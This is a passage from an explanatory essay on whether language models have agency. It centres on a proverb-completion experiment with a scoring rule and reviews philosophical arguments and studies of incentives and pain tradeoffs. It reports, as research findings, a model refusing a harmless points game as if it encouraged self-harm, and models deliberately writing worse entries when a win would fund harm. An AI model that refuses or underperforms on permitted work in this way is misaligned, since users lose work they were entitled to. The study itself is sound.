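The experiment can establish the first three steps if it controls for noise and habit. The move from "because of the rule" to "in order to score points" is the weak point. A vending machine drops a can because someone inserted a coin, but not in order to earn money. The last step depends on what "agent" means, which philosophers disagree about.

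### Whether following the rule is only more prediction

The deflationary reply is that putting the rule in the prompt changes the model's probabilities, so an ending that obeys the rule becomes the probable continuation. On this view, the model generated a probable continuation as usual, without overriding its probabilities.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) apply this view even to models that plan and use software tools. They argue that such systems pick each action by predicting which one would most probably complete the prompt, and so do not deviate from norms. They also describe a model's reasoning as text likely to follow the prompt and some "thinking" keywords. They accept that the results can be new, surprising and valuable, but argue that these systems explore and recombine what they have learned without going beyond it.

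Their contrast between the most likely action and a deviation from norms depends on which distribution defines the norm. For example, "colder" can be the most likely completion of the full prompt but a very unlikely completion of the proverb alone.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue against the deflationary view in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what language models do, but also finds it noteworthy that prediction is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. They agree about the engineering but give two arguments that it is an incomplete description of the models.

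Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer started adding colours and moulds for children. Although people also use WD-40 as a lubricant, the researchers still classify it as a water displacer because they see little evidence that its manufacturer has redesigned it for lubrication. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

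The other argument is that next-token prediction cannot explain why one model is good at baseball questions and another at baking advice, because both models predict the next token. Anyone who says a model only predicts tokens must also explain why they don't go further and say it only does arithmetic.

The same reasoning applies to the proverb. A model that answers "fonder" and one that answers "colder" both predict tokens, so an explanation of the difference has to mention the rule that predictable answers score zero, but not yet a goal. Play-Doh has a function but no goals, so showing that models have functions beyond prediction does not show that they have goals.

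Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that prediction accurately describes the mechanism but does not fully describe a system that uses tools and feeds the results back into its next prompt. Lin also warns against mistaking competence for agency. Good performance on many tasks does not show that a system has beliefs or desires, and Lin would reserve those words for carefully specified functional roles. By this standard, avoiding "fonder" shows competence at following a certain kind of instruction.

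In one of Lin's examples, from a match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a highly effective move that a professional would almost never have chosen. Lin attributes such results to search guided by an explicit measure of success, which AlphaGo's designers had supplied. The move demonstrates AlphaGo's competence but doesn't settle whether it was pursuing a goal of its own or only computing a move that met someone else's goal.

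### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions, one of which is agency.

| Condition | What it requires | What the proverb experiment can test |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | The system acts towards goals, using states that work like beliefs and desires | Very little, since the prompt supplies the only goal |
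| Alternative possibilities | The system has more than one course of action open to it | Whether the model can produce several endings, but not whether it chooses among them |
| Causal control | The system's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does | Whether the rule makes a difference |

The experiment comes closest to testing causal control. List explains this condition with a committee member who raises an arm to vote. The intention to vote "yes" controls the action if the arm would have stayed down without it and would have gone up with it in other similar circumstances. In the proverb task, the aim of scoring points would have to control the model's answer in the same way. But the experimenter adds and removes only the rule, which might trigger the answer without producing any aim. Changing a model's activations while leaving the text alone, as Rana did with the forbidden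 word, comes closer to testing List's condition, but the researcher would still have to show that the altered activations work like a goal.

Computers seem to fail the condition of alternative possibilities, which requires that an agent could have done otherwise, because each step determines the next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete description of the hardware may allow only one output, but if we describe the system as having read a rule and knowing several endings, many outputs are possible. A coarse description of a die also allows six outcomes, though a die doesn't choose, so List counts alternatives only where we have good reason to explain the system's behaviour as an agent's choices.

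A chess computer can be described as choosing the move it considers best, but also as a fixed function from board positions to moves. A thermostat can be described as "believing" that a room is too cold, but a mechanical explanation works just as well. List would not ascribe free will to either, because viewing them as choice-makers explains nothing extra.

A result on one proverb with one rule can be explained without mentioning a goal. The statement "When the prompt penalises predictable answers, the model prints a less common ending" predicts everything the experiment records. The case for agency would be stronger if the model adapted to many unfamiliar rules. For example, it might settle on one unusual answer against a fixed predictor, vary its answers against an adaptive one, and ask for more information when the prompt did not say which it faced. Explaining all of this as separate habits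 would take a much longer description than saying that the model was trying to score.

The philosopher Frank Martela has applied List's conditions to systems built on language models. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela argues that a system has functional free will if we can understand and predict its behaviour only by assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. Martela concludes that Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone, both have functional free will, though not necessarily consciousness.

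These systems combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of carrying out plans. They set goals and revise their tactics when conditions change. A model that supplies one word does none of this, so its success would add little to Martela's case and its failure would not weaken it. Spitenik is fictional, so it illustrates the argument without providing evidence for it.

### Impelled or inclined

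In an older tradition, no result of this experiment would count as evidence of free choice. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a manuscript under peer review, draws on René Descartes and the linguist Noam Chomsky to separate productivity from creativity. Productivity is the ability to make new structures from a system of rules. Creativity, in this sense, is the ability to use language in ways that fit a situation without any identifiable stimulus determining what the speaker says.

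The manuscript argues that people have both abilities and language models have only productivity. Part of the argument comes from Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. Chomsky objected that we can identify the supposed stimulus only after hearing what the speaker says. A language model's stimulus is the prompt, which is known in advance. The manuscript extends the point to agents that work for long periods, since their actions still trace back to someone's instructions.

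On this view, even a perfect score would count against the model's agency, because the more closely its answers depend on the rule, the clearer it is that an external stimulus controls them. Random answers would not show agency either, because free use of language must also be appropriate and purposeful.

However, a person in the same experiment would also be responding to an identifiable stimulus. If someone reads the rule and writes "colder", the rule explains the answer just as well as it does for a model. A defender of the manuscript could say that the person was free to make a joke or leave the room, but the experiment records only the answer, not what the person could have done instead.

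The manuscript also infers too quickly that, because a prompt always produces an output, it determines which one. A prompt explains why a model answers at all, but not why it answers "colder" rather than "forgetful" when sampling can produce either. List replies differently to the complaint that models act only when prompted, arguing that a system could have phases of agency and be inactive between them, like a hibernating animal.

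### The paradox of predictability

Even a very simple device can defeat a predictor, so doing so is not necessarily a sign of free choice. Philosophers discuss such devices as the "paradox of predictability". In a deterministic universe, earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that follows, so a being that knew all of them should be able to predict any event. Yet someone could build a device that acts against any prediction it receives. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*.

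A lamp can do this. If the predictor announces "on", the lamp stays off, and if the predictor announces "off", it lights up. Write 1 for on and 0 for off, and let b(p) be what the lamp does after prediction p. An announced prediction is correct only if

b(p) = p

But the lamp follows b(p) = 1 − p, so it does the opposite of either possible prediction. Even a predictor that knows exactly how the lamp works cannot announce a correct prediction. A bystander who hears the announcement can predict the lamp perfectly, provided the bystander's own prediction is not fed to the lamp.

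A simple program could win the proverb game if it were given each guess. It would print "colder" unless the guess was "colder", in which case it would print "forgetful". The program would never lose a point, but it is no more an agent than a thermostat is, so avoiding the predicted answer is not sufficient for agency.

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that a person who wants to avoid prediction could in principle work out what the predictor will conclude and then do something else, even if the predictor keeps the conclusion secret. Lewis and Richardson (1966) objected in *Scriven on human unpredictability* that this assumes both the person and the predictor can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the person's reasoning, which includes reasoning about the predictor, so there may be no amount of computing time for each that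 lets both finish.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that Bob's ability to defy a prediction he knows about does not stop Alice from predicting him privately. She needs only slightly more computing power than he has, just as a single program running for about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps.

The predictor in the proverb experiment does not announce its guess, but a model can work out that a fixed predictor will guess "fonder", just as Scriven's person works out the prediction, and then answer differently. This fails against a predictor that has an exact copy of the model, because it can compute any greedy answer in advance. The model can then avoid the predicted answer only by using randomness that the predictor cannot see. Success of that kind would not show agency, because a coin toss can supply the same randomness.

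Some philosophers use the paradox to defend compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a deterministic universe. Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the paradox does not support compatibilism. The lamp gives some reason to agree, since it makes every announced prediction false without having a will.

### Why failure would not rule out agency

People are also bad at being unpredictable, as Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines showed, but this is not usually taken as evidence that they lack agency. Predictable behaviour can even come from having clear reasons. List prefers drinks without alcohol, so friends can predict List's order at every restaurant, but List still chooses the drink. Likewise, a model that always answers "colder" could be predictable because it has good grounds for preferring that word.

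What a failure shows about agency depends mostly on its cause. A model that avoids "cheddar" but gives "gouda", its own usual answer, has acted on a mistaken prediction about itself, and agents often act on mistaken beliefs. A model might also give a proverb's familiar ending because it treats quoting correctly as more important than the points, which would score zero but could still be goal-directed.

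Other failures are stronger evidence against agency. Hermes-4 concluded in its reasoning that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU". This suggests that its conclusion did not control its answer, so the answer fails List's standard of causal control. But List accepts that a person can lack control while sleepwalking and have it at other times, so one such answer does not show that the model always lacks it.

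It would be stronger evidence against agency if a model failed across many rules and tasks, including ones where it had the information it needed and no competing instruction. Such a model would show little goal-directed behaviour.

### Whether promised points motivate a model

The line "Predictable answers score 0" both indicates what kind of answer the experimenter wants and offers a reward for giving it. A model could use the information even if the reward had no effect.

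Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the effect of rewards separately. They first asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people from a particular country, and used the choices to estimate how each model ranked the outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the estimates, so the stated preferences were consistent.

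The models then entered imaginary writing competitions. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt:

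| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added plea to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The comparison of preferred and dispreferred outcomes covered 8,400 pairs and had a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. A small effect is possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for more effort. The writing also did not improve when a model ranked the two outcomes further apart. Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason only on the essay task, where it made no difference.

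*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the same experiment, includes readers' objections. One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did affect the writing, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their reasoning. Another reader asked how people would behave. The experiment had no human comparison, which is a real gap because people might not write a better essay about bicycle lanes to save pandas either.

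The sample prompt in the post also told the model to focus solely on the essay topic, which may have discouraged it from taking the prize into account. Harmful outcomes still had an effect, so this instruction did not block all influence, but it could have weakened a small one. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. They also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how well it performs tasks.

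Three other studies from 2026 also found gaps between models' behaviour and their incentives or stated preferences. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that verbal incentives had almost no effect in four tasks when they only restated an objective the model already had. In one task, the prompt told a model managing an inbox that its performance depended on how much of the user's attention went to core work. The paper warns against concluding that no incentive works, since the finding does not cover incentives that change the payoffs within a task.

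In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), promising money to a small Mistral model with 7 billion parameters raised the motivation it reported before a task from 81.0 to 85.0, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' answers and used them to predict the final rounds of games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff, which is the part of those games most like points.

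A version of the proverb experiment could separate the effect of information from that of reward by changing only the reward. The experimenter would always ask for an acceptable ending other than the usual one, and would offer nothing, 1 point, 1,000 points, or an outcome the model had ranked highly. The prompts should be ones on which the model deviates about half the time, so that a larger reward could still raise the rate. With 200 independent answers per condition, the 95% interval for a difference between two conditions would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 percentage points would take about 800 answers per condition.

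If higher stakes made no difference, the scoring rule would probably be working as an instruction. This would show that the promised points did not motivate the answer, but the model could still have a goal, such as following instructions.

### Giving up points to avoid pain

A prompt can also set points against other considerations. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from animal research, in which scientists test, for example, whether an animal will tolerate an uncomfortable temperature to reach better food. They asked nine models to maximise their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and told them they would receive the number of points they chose. In a control condition, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

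The researchers then stated that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain. They varied its intensity from 1 to 10, or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", with 50 runs at each level. In a separate experiment, choosing 2 brought pleasure instead. They modelled the probability of choosing 3 as

P(3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × intensity)))

If β₁ is negative, stronger pain makes a model less likely to choose 3, and the probability that it does falls to one half at an intensity of −β₀/β₁. On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched once the pain passed a threshold. Each extra unit of pain multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of choosing 3 by 0.06. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level. Most models gave up points more readily to avoid pain than to gain pleasure, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet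 almost never gave them up for pleasure.

These results show that prompting a model to maximise points does not guarantee that it will. They do not show that the models felt pain or expected to. The pain and the points existed only in the prompt. Keeling and colleagues say that the experiment is not a test of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They also suggest that a model may represent how strongly pain motivates people and reproduce human choices without being motivated itself.

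Safety training is another possible explanation, especially for models that avoided even the mildest pain. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play and said it would not encourage self-harm. Some models also seemed to misread the verbal scale. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating".

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) raises the concern that models may react to the everyday meaning of "pain" or just compare levels of intensity, so it replaced pain and pleasure with more specific outcomes, such as deletion of the model or free time. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reran the original game on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model. The model avoided pain almost completely at all levels, so it showed no gradual trade-off. It often gave up points for pleasure when the prompt described the pleasure with a number, but mostly maximised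 points when the prompt described it in words.

Researchers can also try to induce a pain-like state without mentioning it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) examines experiments that add a pattern associated with pain to a model's activations and then offer it a choice of buttons, some of them harmful. When the alternative to a harmful button turned on a desk lamp, the pain pattern led to far more harmful choices than a sadness pattern did. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the gap shrank, and in one 32-billion-parameter model it nearly disappeared, at 56.2% for pain and 55.9% for sadness. An experiment with only the disconnected switch could have missed an effect specific to pain. Experiments that use points need equally careful comparisons before anyone attributes a model's choice to the points.

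### Obeying an instruction and deviating unasked

A model that answers "colder" under the scoring rule is obeying the experimenter when it departs from its usual answer, just as a guest in costume at a costume party is doing what the invitation asked. Independence would require a departure that nobody requested, and the experiment is poorly suited to finding one.

| Kind of deviation | Example | Whether the experiment can detect it |
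|---|---|---|
| Obedience | "Colder" when predictable answers score zero | Yes |
| Habit | "Gouda" for a cheese, without any rule | Yes, by comparing the model with other models |
| An unrequested response to the situation | Avoiding "fonder" on a card for a couple whose long separation ended their relationship | Only with additional prompts |
| Departure from the rule itself | "Fonder", with an explanation of why the model ignored the points | It would count as a failure |

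A model that always names "gouda" is giving its usual answer, even if other models rarely give it. Nobody asked the model to favor gouda, but a habit like this is not a decision to depart from what it would normally say.

The studies of incentives and pain contain better candidates for initiative by a model. Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote worse essays when winning would fund something harmful, although the prompt asked for good ones. Claude 3 Opus refused to play a game whose instructions allowed only a single digit as a reply. No one had asked the models to depart from their instructions. The researchers in both cases point to post-training as the likely source. On List's account, this does not rule out initiative, because people need not have controlled everything that shaped their values. On the Cartesian view, both departures would still be responses to a prompt.

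To test whether a model avoids the usual ending without being told to, an experimenter could give it only a reason to do so. One prompt might ask it to finish "Absence makes the heart grow ..." on a card for a couple who have just reunited. A matched prompt would describe a couple whose time apart ended their relationship. If the model wrote "fonder" only on the first card, that would be evidence that it responds to reasons, though the reason would still come from the prompt.

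Testing for more initiative than this requires longer tasks. List regards initiative as a matter of degree that depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. An agent that wrote hundreds of cards over several weeks would have many chances to change its usual endings without being told to. The experimenter could then check whether the changes improved the cards, and whether the agent made them without any change in its latest instructions.
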